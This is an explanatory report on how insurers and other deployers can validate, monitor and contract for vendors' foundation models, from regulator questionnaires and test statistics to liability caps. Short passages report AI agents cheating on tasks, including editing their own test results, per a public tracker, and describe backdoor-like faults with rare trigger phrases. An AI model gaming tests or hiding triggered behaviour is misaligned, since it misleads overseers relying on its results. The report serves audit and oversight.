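The NAIC has been testing a questionnaire that regulators can use to examine the AI systems that insurers build or buy. The pilot began in March 2026 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The states planned to send the questionnaire mainly to insurers based in their own state and to rely on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential. Some added it to examinations they had already scheduled, while others sent it separately.

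The NAIC renamed the questionnaire the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. It is neither a certification nor a new law, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains. The August draft has four parts:

- Exhibit A asks how many AI systems the insurer uses in each area, such as marketing, underwriting and claims. It counts generalized linear models, generative or agentic systems and other machine learning separately.
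- Exhibit B covers governance, including how the insurer validates and tests systems from vendors and how often it does so.
- Exhibit C deals with high-risk models.
- Exhibit D deals with the data that models use.

A regulator can stop after the first part if the answers show little risk. This should help departments with few specialists, as long as insurers know what they have bought. An insurer might not realize that a claims contractor had added a language model to its software. The draft therefore also asks about AI used by outside firms that provide actuarial, claims and other professional services.

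The pilot has so far changed the questionnaire but produced no published findings about insurers. The participating states met almost weekly and surveyed the companies involved. By the end of August they had clarified terms such as "materiality" and "direct consumer impact" and revised how the form handles generalized linear models. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the pilot's scope had broadened. The NAIC's August materials include no totals for the models insurers reported and no results on how well insurers had validated vendors' systems.

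Imsirovic told the regulators that when he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop. Most of what he learned about their practices came from conversation rather than written procedures. He wanted to see cases where a reviewer had changed a result or the company had retested a system after a vendor's update. He noted that insurers can find it much harder to obtain the right to test a vendor's system and be told of important updates than to set up their own controls.

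The working group in charge planned two more rounds of public comment and possible adoption at the autumn meeting. It scheduled discussions for October 8, November 2 and November 16, but NAIC's *2026 Charges* page for the group records no vote. The final supplement would still go to insurers, not vendors. A regulator could learn from it that an insurer had never tested a vendor's model, but would need the vendor's cooperation to find out whether the model was sound.

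## What a deployer can validate in a foundation model

In its questionnaire, the NAIC asks insurers how they validate vendors' systems but sets no standard for a good answer. American bank regulators wrote such a standard in 2011, before deployers used foundation models. Its central rule, that a company must validate its own use of a model even if the vendor keeps the code secret, also appears in European insurance law and in the professional standards of American actuaries. A deployer can apply much of the bank regulators' standard to a foundation model, but the tests are harder to design and provide weaker evidence.

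### The bank regulators' rules of 2011

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve jointly issued guidance on models in April 2011. OCC (2011) expected a bank to obtain evidence from the vendor of how it had built and tested a model, including the conditions in which the model might not work, and then to validate its own use of the model.

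If the vendor withheld the code, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes an input slightly and checks whether the output moves by a sensible amount. In benchmarking, it compares the output with another model's output or with other data. The bank also had to compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers, and it needed a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model or went out of business.

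A deployer that writes its own inputs to a foundation model can run a sensitivity analysis, which GEICO could not have done on its credit scores. Benchmarking is also easy because several developers sell competing models, but the OCC warned that a match between two models can give false comfort. This warning probably applies more strongly to foundation models, which may share mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text.

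### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

The bank agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the same principles apply when a bank cannot obtain a vendor's code, data or method. The bank should understand the model's design and performance, validate it, and keep checking that it is accurate and fit for purpose. But the new text drops the call for a contingency plan. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face criticism solely for departing from it.

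A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The main American guidance on validating a vendor's model therefore does not cover the foundation models that banks are now adopting.

Banks still have to control these systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the footnote as leaving generative AI under the general risk management expectations for banks. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC said it would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the OCC (2026) proposed new guidance on managing third parties of all kinds.

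On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces the framework, which deals mainly with generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). It ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do, not to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

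Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the parts of the OCC framework that bear on validation. A bank may adapt its checks to a model that gives varying answers or that a vendor updates continuously. It may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. It may also test fallback processes, which restores part of the contingency planning that the April guidance dropped. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, so none of this is binding. It mostly describes what examiners may ask.

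### European insurers and American actuaries

European law is stricter but narrower in scope. Solvency II, the EU directive on how much capital insurers must hold, lets an insurer calculate the amount with its own model if the supervisor approves. Article 126, which appears in EIOPA's *External models and data*, requires an insurer that uses a third party's model or data to still meet all the requirements for its own model, including validation and documentation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) adds a duty to monitor the limitations of external models. The British version of this duty, in the PRA's *External Models and Data*, states that its purpose is for the insurer to keep meeting all the requirements while it uses the external model.

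These rules cover capital calculations, so they would not apply to a chatbot that answers customers. They do not relax a requirement for an insurer that cannot show how a vendor's model meets it.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, in effect for American actuaries since October 2020, grew out of hurricane and earthquake models, which rest on sciences most actuaries have not studied. Under the standard, an actuary who cannot fully understand another party's model must disclose how far the work relies on it and make a reasonable attempt to learn its original purpose, how it generally works, what it is most sensitive to, and its main strengths and limitations. The actuary must also check that the output makes sense, for example by comparing it with past results or with another model.

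This standard suits foundation models fairly well, because it accepts that a careful professional may use a model without understanding it completely. The hard part is determining which inputs the model is sensitive to. A hurricane model's vendor can tell an insurer that roof type greatly affects the results. A foundation model's output may change with the order of two sentences or the layout of a scanned page, and the developer may not know whether this happens with a particular customer's documents, so the deployer has to find out by experiment.

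The bank, insurance and actuarial rules differ in legal force, but a deployer that followed the best of each would document what it uses the model for, test the model on the deployer's own data, monitor it, and plan for losing access to it.

### How a foundation model differs from a score

An insurer might use a foundation model to read car repair estimates and recommend what to pay. The model may, for example, recommend too little, invent a part, miss an exclusion in the policy, or reach the right amount for a bad reason. Someone has to decide which of these are errors before anyone can count them.

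A foundation model can also give different answers to the same input, unlike a scoring formula, which always gives the same result for the same credit report. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, usually drawing each one at random from a list of likely candidates. It might recommend $2,400 for an estimate on Monday and $2,900 for the same estimate on Tuesday. If it fails on a particular estimate one time in 20, a single run has a 95 percent chance of missing the problem, and 20 runs still have about a 36 percent chance of missing it.

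The model may also change without warning. The contract determines whether the developer has to announce an update, and some updates affect only the software around the model.

Lastly, the insurer may have no outcome data, comparable to later claims, to test the model against. If the model recommends $2,400 when the policy entitled the customer to $2,900, and the customer accepts, no later event exposes the mistake. The insurer could compare the recommendations with its own past payments, but those may also have been too low, which is the same weakness as in the tuning of Colossus. Somebody has to re-examine the estimate and decide what the right amount was.

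### A test procedure

The insurer could test its repair tool as follows.

1. **Define failure.** Before anyone sees the model's output, claims managers write down what counts as a failure. It might be a recommendation more than $300 away from what a senior adjuster would pay, or any statement about the car or policy that is not in the file. They also decide how many failures would stop the project.
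2. **Sample real inputs.** The insurer draws estimates at random from recent claims, including bad scans and unusual vehicles. It keeps them away from the staff who write the model's instructions, since those staff could otherwise adjust the instructions to fit the test. It can add extra examples of rare, expensive claims, but should report their results separately.
3. **Fix the version.** The insurer records the exact model version, its own instructions, the settings for randomness, and any tools or documents the model can use. It is testing this whole combination, and a change to any part of it could change the results.
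4. **Grade the answers.** Two adjusters grade each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. Another AI model could do some of the grading more cheaply, but the insurer would first have to check its grades against those of the adjusters. The insurer should also have adjusters process some of the same estimates without the model, because a failure rate means little until the insurer knows how often its own staff fail.
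5. **Rerun after changes.** When the developer, or the insurer itself, changes something, the insurer runs the old and new versions on the same estimates and looks at every case where they differ.
6. **Monitor live use.** Each week adjusters check a random sample of real recommendations. The insurer also tracks complaints and the cases in which staff overrule the model. The OCC advised banks in 2011 that a high rate of overrides often means a model needs revision.

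The insurer should also keep enough trained adjusters to process estimates by hand if the developer withdraws the model. Skipping this may become expensive as adjusters leave and the insurer does not replace them, though insurers may be tempted to skip it when the tool works well.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the insurer tests 3,000 estimates and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is:

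(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

With a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests is about 5 percent. With any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely. If all 3,000 tests pass, the insurer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. More generally, statisticians put this upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n tests without a failure.

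| Tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that limit allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A test of 3,000 estimates that finds no failures thus still does not rule out about 1,000 failures in a million uses. A large insurer might accept those failures if each were a $300 error, for a total of $300,000, but it should not accept them if each were a refusal to pay for a safe brake repair.

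Each step down the table takes ten times as much testing. If an adjuster takes ten minutes to grade each estimate, grading 3,000 estimates would take 500 hours, and grading 30,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Few deployers have the staff time to show by testing alone that a serious failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses.

The 0.1 percent upper limit on the failure rate holds only if the 3,000 tests are independent, the graders catch every failure, and no test fails. If the insurer instead runs 300 estimates ten times each, and failures depend mainly on the estimate, the limit is closer to 1 percent. If the graders miss one failure in five, the limit rises to 0.125 percent. A single failure among the 3,000 answers raises it to about 0.16 percent.

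An average can also hide a high failure rate in a small group of cases. If motorcycles make up 2 percent of the sample, the insurer has tested only 60 of them. Even if all 60 results are clean, the failure rate for motorcycles could still be almost 5 percent. An insurer with many motorcycle customers would need a separate test for motorcycles.

Live monitoring can catch a large deterioration but not a small one. Suppose the failure rate rises to 0.5 percent after an update, and adjusters check 200 recommendations a week. They have a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures in the first week, but only about a 2 percent chance of seeing none in four weeks. If the rate rose from 0.05 to 0.1 percent, twice as many customers would be affected, but the adjusters would probably not notice for a very long time.

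### Changes to a model with the same name

These figures apply only to the version the insurer tested. Many developers let customers choose a fixed version, but some things may still change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that a provider may replace the software or hardware that runs the model, or modify the model itself to block a new way of getting around its safeguards.

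The same work offers a way to detect such changes from the probabilities a model assigns to every candidate token before choosing one. Some services return these probabilities on request, as logarithms. The customer sends the same short prompt at regular intervals, records the probabilities, and uses simple statistics to separate a real change from ordinary noise. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning, which is one small adjustment in further training. But only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned the necessary data. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for customers with no special access, and aims to make each check cheap enough to repeat often.

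A detector of this kind can show that something about the service has changed, but not whether the repair recommendations have become better or worse. The insurer would still have to rerun its own test to find that out. With the detector, it can save those 500 hours of grading for when a change has probably occurred.

### Detecting a substituted model

A reseller may charge a deployer for one model and deliver a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 services from resellers that offered well-known models at lower prices or in regions where the developer did not sell them. Eleven failed a check of whether they were running the promised model, and another three behaved quite differently from the official service. These were unofficial resellers, so the figures do not apply to buying from a developer or a large cloud company.

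Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, developed a test based on obscure facts. Nearly all models know common facts, and a model asked about very obscure ones may give a different answer each time. In between are questions to which a particular model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models do not share. The test has three stages:

1. The tester collects such questions from the official service and keeps those to which the model gives a stable answer.
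2. The tester asks them again, to measure how often the official model disagrees with its own earlier answers.
3. The tester puts the questions to the reseller's service and checks whether it disagrees significantly more often.

In the experiments, official models repeated their recorded answers 84 to 93 percent of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44 to 79 percent of the time. The test caught all 155 substitutions that might have saved a reseller money or trouble. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, but by the arithmetic above, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 17 percent. Another 30 checks with altered settings also raised no false alarms.

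Fang and colleagues then tried the test on 28 services from six platforms and found seven that did not match the official model. The test allows a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, so chance might explain one or two of the mismatches but is very unlikely to explain all seven. Once the questions were ready, checking a service that claimed to run GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents.

A reseller can make substitution harder to spot by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this for models whose weights are public. The tester runs the genuine model on its own computer and measures how surprising each answer from the service would be if that model had written it:

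z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The method corrects for this by finding the level of randomness at which the scores for the whole batch center on zero. If a provider has substituted another model, some individual answers still look odd after this correction, so the tester counts those with a z above 3. The service fails if that count is higher than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

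The researchers tried this on 26 services they classed as honest, and the highest false alarm rate for any one service was 6.9 percent. A deployer that checked that service every week would get three or four false alarms a year. The researchers simulated cheating by mixing a substitute model's answers with genuine ones. For the figures below, they sent requests as an ordinary customer would, and the substitute answered 10 percent of 200 requests for Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model with public weights.

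| Substitute | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model of a different design | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer's platform | 0% |

The last row matters most to a deployer worried about version changes. The test almost never detected the previous release when it came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the requests did not help, and the detection rate was only 7 percent even when that release answered a quarter of them. The same release was much easier to detect when it came from another provider, so how a company runs a model can matter as much to detection as which model it runs.

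A dishonest provider could also recognize the test and answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raised this problem and recommended test questions that look like normal traffic. It also proposed a test for models with public weights. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, that test never detected a substitute that answered 10 percent of 200 requests, but *API-TAIL* had adapted the test to its own conditions and was promoting a rival method.

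A deployer cannot run a genuine copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. The fact-based test works for these models because it uses the official service as its reference, but it assumes that the service runs the right model. It could reveal that a developer had altered its own model only if the deployer had saved answers from before the change.

### What output tests miss

The research on substitution also gives a rough measure of how much a tester loses with less access. Calculating how surprising an answer is requires the probability of every possible token, which the tester gets by running the weights. *API-TAIL* found that detection on long answers fell by 62 percentage points when the tester used only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. With access to probabilities, the log probability method detected one step of fine-tuning, whereas text alone was not enough to detect an entire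 previous release. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because one looked for a change in a whole service and the other for a partial substitution, but together they suggest that less access makes changes harder to detect.

Faults with rare triggers are a greater problem for safety. Suppose the model approves any amount when an estimate contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one estimate in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 estimates has about a 3 percent chance of including it. In 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued that testers with access to the model's weights can do more than sample at random. They can calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a bad answer, study its internal computations, or train it a little further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. They could still miss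 the phrase.

An insurer that examined the weights would learn about the model in general, but it would still have to validate its own instructions, its scanned estimates and what its staff do with a recommendation. Florida's hurricane reviews divide the work in the same way and leave each insurer responsible for its own data. The deployer of a foundation model is well placed to validate its own use of the model, but it usually has to trust the developer, or an auditor the developer has given access, about the model itself.

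### System cards, templates and public trackers

Deployers can get some of the evidence they can't produce themselves from the model's developer, which can look inside the model and run far more tests than most customers can. Large developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a model before release and what problems they found. The insurer can turn the weaknesses in a system card into its own test cases. If the card reports that the model sometimes misreads tables, for example, the insurer should test it on plenty of estimates that contain tables.

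A system card resembles the evidence that bank regulators expected from vendors in 2011, but it is written for every possible customer at once and may contain nothing about insurance. The developer also chooses what to include, so two cards can be hard to compare. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has drafted templates for documenting AI models and datasets more consistently. According to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, NIST took comments until September 16, 2026 and intends the draft to become the basis of a voluntary standard. Common templates would help a small deployer notice what a developer has left out, but developers could still decline to use them.

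Deployers can use public comparisons, which do not depend on the developer's own account. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ran from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so the developer's name is a poor predictor of a model's behavior. A deployer would need a very good reason to choose a model that ranks among the worst in such a comparison for unsupervised work.

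A model can rank well on the list and still be unsuitable for a particular use. An average of 0.8 percent over 25 equally weighted scenarios could mean that a model cheats 20 percent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. If the insurer's task resembles that scenario, 20 percent is the relevant figure. Conversely, a model that often cheats when it can edit its own test results might be harmless in a task that gives it nothing to edit.

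The insurer may also face failures unrelated to honesty, since an honest model can still misread a blurred figure on a repair bill. The Federal Reserve states in its 2026 guidance that even a sound model that produces accurate results carries high risk if a company misapplies it. The insurer can best use a tracker and a few system cards to narrow ten candidate models to two, so that its adjusters can spend their 500 hours of grading on models it might use.

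## Contracts, courts and who bears the loss

Testing reduces the number of failures a deployer has to pay for, but some will still occur. To share that cost, the deployer would first look to its contract with the developer, but the standard contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leave nearly all of the loss with the deployer.

### Three developers' standard terms

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, and Google Cloud's general terms as they stood in April 2026. A customer that does not negotiate gets these terms.

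| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | The service will match its documentation | None in the main terms |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees; $5,000 for free services |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud, infringing the other party's intellectual property |
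| What the developer indemnifies | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| What the customer indemnifies | Claims over its inputs and prohibited uses | Claims over its applications, content and prohibited uses | Claims over its applications, data and prohibited uses |
| Developer's right to end the contract without a breach | 30 days' notice | Only in special cases, such as insolvency | 30 days' notice |
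| Customer's right to audit the model | None | None | None in the main terms |

According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, a new version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, with the same 12-month cap.

Only OpenAI promises anything about how its service performs. If the documentation says the model accepts scanned estimates and it does not, the customer has a claim. If the model reads the scan and recommends $2,400 instead of $2,900, the customer probably has none, because OpenAI does not guarantee accurate output and makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating it. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer who uses its agents decides what access they get, must supervise them, and is responsible for what they do, including what they buy.

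Anthropic also leaves the customer to judge whether an output suits its purpose and needs human review. The customer must warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. That warning makes sense for a research assistant, but it is much less useful to a policyholder who is offered $2,400 and cannot see how the model read the repair estimate.

Smaller vendors often promise less. 88 percent of AI vendors capped their liability, according to March 2025 figures from TermScout, which rates contracts, and Stanford's CodeX center. Only 33 percent offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17 percent promised that the product would match its documentation.

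### What a 12-month cap is worth

Suppose an insurer pays a developer $600,000 a year, and a fault in the model costs the insurer $20 million in refunds, penalties and legal fees. The most it could recover under the cap is:

$600,000 / $20,000,000 = 3 percent

The result depends on what the insurer has already paid.

| Situation | Cap | Share of a $20 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| The fault appears after a full year of payments | $600,000 | 3% |
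| The fault appears after two months | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| The insurer negotiated a cap of three years' fees | $1,800,000 | 9% |

A deployer is thus least protected soon after launch, when it also knows least about how the model behaves on its own cases.

These figures are upper limits. The insurer would have to show that the developer broke a promise or was otherwise legally at fault, which is hard when the contract supplies the model "as is". It would also have to show that its losses were direct, because all three contracts generally exclude indirect losses. The two sides could dispute whether refunds to policyholders are direct losses. Anthropic's contract also excludes the cost of buying a replacement service.

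A developer that knew about a serious fault and concealed it could owe more than the liability cap in its contract. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, and Google Cloud's does not apply to fraud. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they limit liability only as far as the law permits. California law governs the contract for most customers, and it does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud.

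Developers have a reasonable case for some cap on their liability. If a $20 million loss has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an unlimited promise to cover it would cost the developer an average of $200,000 a year, a third of what this customer pays. The developer also sells the same model to many other companies, so one fault could bring claims from all of them at once. And the insurer chose the task and knows how much money depends on it. These arguments are much weaker if the developer had already found the fault and did not disclose it.

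The public may learn little about how such claims turn out. Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes to binding arbitration, which is usually private, while Google Cloud sends most American customers to the courts of Santa Clara County, California.

### Indemnities in both directions

The developers' indemnities cover claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, such as a copyright, but not claims that the output was wrong, discriminatory or dangerous. Google Cloud says its protection covers both generated output and the data it used for training. The protection applies to a list of qualifying products, which includes generally available versions of Gemini.

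Even in a copyright case, exclusions can leave the customer without an indemnity. OpenAI's indemnity for output does not apply if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature, modified the output, or combined it with products OpenAI did not provide. Read literally, this could deny the indemnity to an insurer that pastes the model's text into a letter generated by its own claims system. Anthropic and Google Cloud also exclude combinations, but only to the extent that the combination gave rise to the claim, which is fairer to a company that builds a product around the model. OpenAI gives no indemnity for its beta services.

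The customer's promises to the developer can be much broader. Suppose a policyholder sues both the insurer and OpenAI because the insurer's claims tool paid too little. OpenAI's agreement requires the customer, here the insurer, to cover any claim "related to" an application it built, with no exception for a fault in the model. The insurer might have to pay for OpenAI's defense and any damages against it. The agreement exempts indemnities from its cap, so the insurer might owe OpenAI far more than the $600,000 maximum it could recover from OpenAI for its own losses.

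Google Cloud has a similar clause for claims arising from a customer's application. Anthropic asks less of customers, who cover claims over their inputs and over uses that break the rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

Google also forbids uses in which a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or property damage. In October 2026 it extended its restrictions to AI agents, according to ConductAtlas. A tool that can refuse to pay for a brake repair is closer to a forbidden use than one that summarizes policies. If the insurer broke this rule, it would have to cover resulting claims against Google.

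### Notice of changes and help with regulators

OpenAI may update its services and must notify the customer if an update materially reduces what the services can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, followed by a 30-day notice period. An insurer that wanted to repeat its 500 hours of grading before deciding would need 13 adjusters working on nothing else that week. OpenAI might not have to notify the customer of an update that leaves every function in place but makes the model worse at reading estimates.

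ConductAtlas reports that Google promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or a material function. In a 2020 version of the terms, Google Cloud did not owe this notice if it supplied a materially similar replacement, and it could make changes to comply with the law, deal with a security risk or avoid a substantial burden. If a new version of Gemini counts as a materially similar replacement for the one a customer tested, the customer might get no notice under this clause.

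Anthropic's commercial terms require 30 days' notice of most contract changes and of price increases, but set no notice period for changing or retiring a model. Anthropic may also suspend a customer if serving it would materially raise Anthropic's costs, and it accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. The contract alone therefore gives an insurer little assurance that a model it has validated will still be available six months later.

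None of the three main agreements gives the customer a right to examine the model or its test results. OpenAI will supply an independent auditor's report once a year, and Anthropic makes similar reports available, but these reports cover security, not the accuracy of the model's output.

The developers have more power to question their customers than the reverse. Anthropic can request information to check that a customer is following its usage policy, and Google Cloud may review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation. Customers must report unauthorized access to their accounts, but the main terms don't require the developer to report a newly discovered fault in a model. Separate data processing agreements cover personal data, but a model can give wrong answers without a data breach.

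Insurance regulators expect insurers to seek contracts that oblige vendors to cooperate with an inquiry, but the standard terms include no such promise. Their confidentiality clauses could even slow an inquiry. If a regulator demanded a confidential document that Anthropic had given an insurer, the insurer could hand it over as the law required. But unless the law forbade it, the insurer would have to notify Anthropic and "fully cooperate" with any effort to prevent or narrow the disclosure. Google Cloud's clause, by contrast, drops the duties to notify and assist Google when they could obstruct a government investigation.

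### Who can negotiate

All three developers allow signed changes to their standard terms or have a separate order form for individual deals. A large bank can use these to ask for a higher cap or a longer notice period. The bank brings in a lot of revenue, employs lawyers who regularly negotiate such contracts, and can credibly threaten to choose another developer. But a few days of legal work might cost the developer more than its profit from a customer that spends $20,000 a year.

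The US government's contract shows what a very large buyer can get. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved its own version of OpenAI's agreement on April 30, 2026. It differs from the standard terms in several ways:

- The customer does not indemnify OpenAI.
- The customer gets back unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service it has contracted for.
- The cap does not apply to fraud, or to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence.
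- OpenAI may suspend the service only when the law requires it or in a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary.
- Disputes follow federal contract law instead of going to private arbitration.

Some of these changes resulted more from law than from bargaining. Federal agencies generally cannot promise to cover a supplier's losses without limit, so OpenAI had to drop the clause requiring that to make the sale. The government still accepted the 12-month cap on ordinary losses, the "as is" terms, the five-day window for leaving and an indemnity limited to intellectual property. A mid-sized insurer is unlikely to get much better terms on those points.

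Small deployers can sometimes get better terms by buying from a company that specializes in their industry. A startup that sells claims software only to insurers may accept duties that OpenAI would refuse, because it needs the customer. But the startup may not have enough money to honor them. If it has $2 million in assets, an indemnity for $20 million in losses would leave at least $18 million uncovered.

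### What courts have made deployers and vendors answer for

A contract with the developer can shift a loss between the two companies, but it doesn't remove the deployer's obligations to its customers or a regulator. If an insurance policy promises to pay for a repair, the insurer owes the full amount whether an adjuster or a model mishandled the claim. A contractual cap on the developer's liability doesn't reduce that amount, because the policyholder never agreed to the cap.

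In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, over a wrong answer from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after a death in the family, and the chatbot told him that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer.

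Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not consider whether a vendor should share the cost. Still, the decision suggests that a general warning to check the output may not protect a deployer, since the airline lost even though the correct policy was one click away.

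In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the vendor of hiring software rather than the employers that used it. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected each time. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. The federal laws involved apply to employers and can also cover their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly handed their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants to its software.

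In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. But the case shows that a vendor can face a claim from people who were never its customers, and the liability cap in its contract with the employer does not bind them.

The reasoning is harder to apply to a foundation model's developer. Judge Lin distinguished Workday's software from a simple tool such as a spreadsheet, which does not take part in the decision. A company that sells a finished product for screening applicants looks much like Workday. A developer whose general model follows instructions written by the insurer can argue that it supplied only a tool, although the model contributes far more to the decision than a spreadsheet does. Treating the vendor as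 an agent would not release the deployer, but it would give the injured person a second company to sue, which matters most when the deployer is small.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. To claim against the manufacturer, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

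The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, loss of personal data files and damage to property, except property used only for work. It does not compensate purely financial losses, so a policyholder whose repair claim was underpaid would need to rely on the insurance contract or another law. It would be more relevant if, for example, dangerous advice from a medical product built on a foundation model hurt a patient.

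A company that sells such a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another firm's model performs most of its functions. The model's developer may also be liable as the maker of a defective component. The patient can claim the full amount from either company, and neither can use a contract to reduce what it owes the patient. Their contract can still affect how they split the cost afterwards. If the patient collects €5 million from the seller, a 12-month cap could leave the seller with most of that cost.

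The directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A seller that never received the developer's test results cannot disclose them, so a claimant who needs them has a good reason to sue the developer too. The deployer's own contract usually gives it no comparable right to evidence.

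The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for discrimination or purely financial loss therefore still depend largely on each country's rules of proof, which can be hard to meet when nobody outside the developer can inspect the model.

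### Insurance for the deployer

A deployer can insure itself against some of the losses its contract leaves it with, but it first has to find out which policy would cover them. A general liability policy typically covers bodily injury, property damage and some other harms, including defamation. It would not normally pay for an underpaid claim or bad financial advice. Those losses fall under professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover.

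Since January 2026, ISO, the former rating bureau, has offered insurers standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and the other covered harms if they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for the group of harms that includes defamation. Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions, so similar companies may have quite different cover. A deployer should check for them at each renewal, because an insurer can add one without changing anything else in the policy.

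Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. These insurers need to know how well the tool worked at the start, so a deployer without test records may find the cover expensive or unavailable.

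If the insurer with the $20 million loss had bought a policy that paid up to $10 million after the first $1 million, it would collect $10 million and bear the other $10 million, less anything it recovered from the developer. The company that sold the policy would normally gain the right to pursue the developer in the deployer's place, subject to the same 12-month cap. A low cap in the developer's contract can therefore raise the price of the deployer's insurance.

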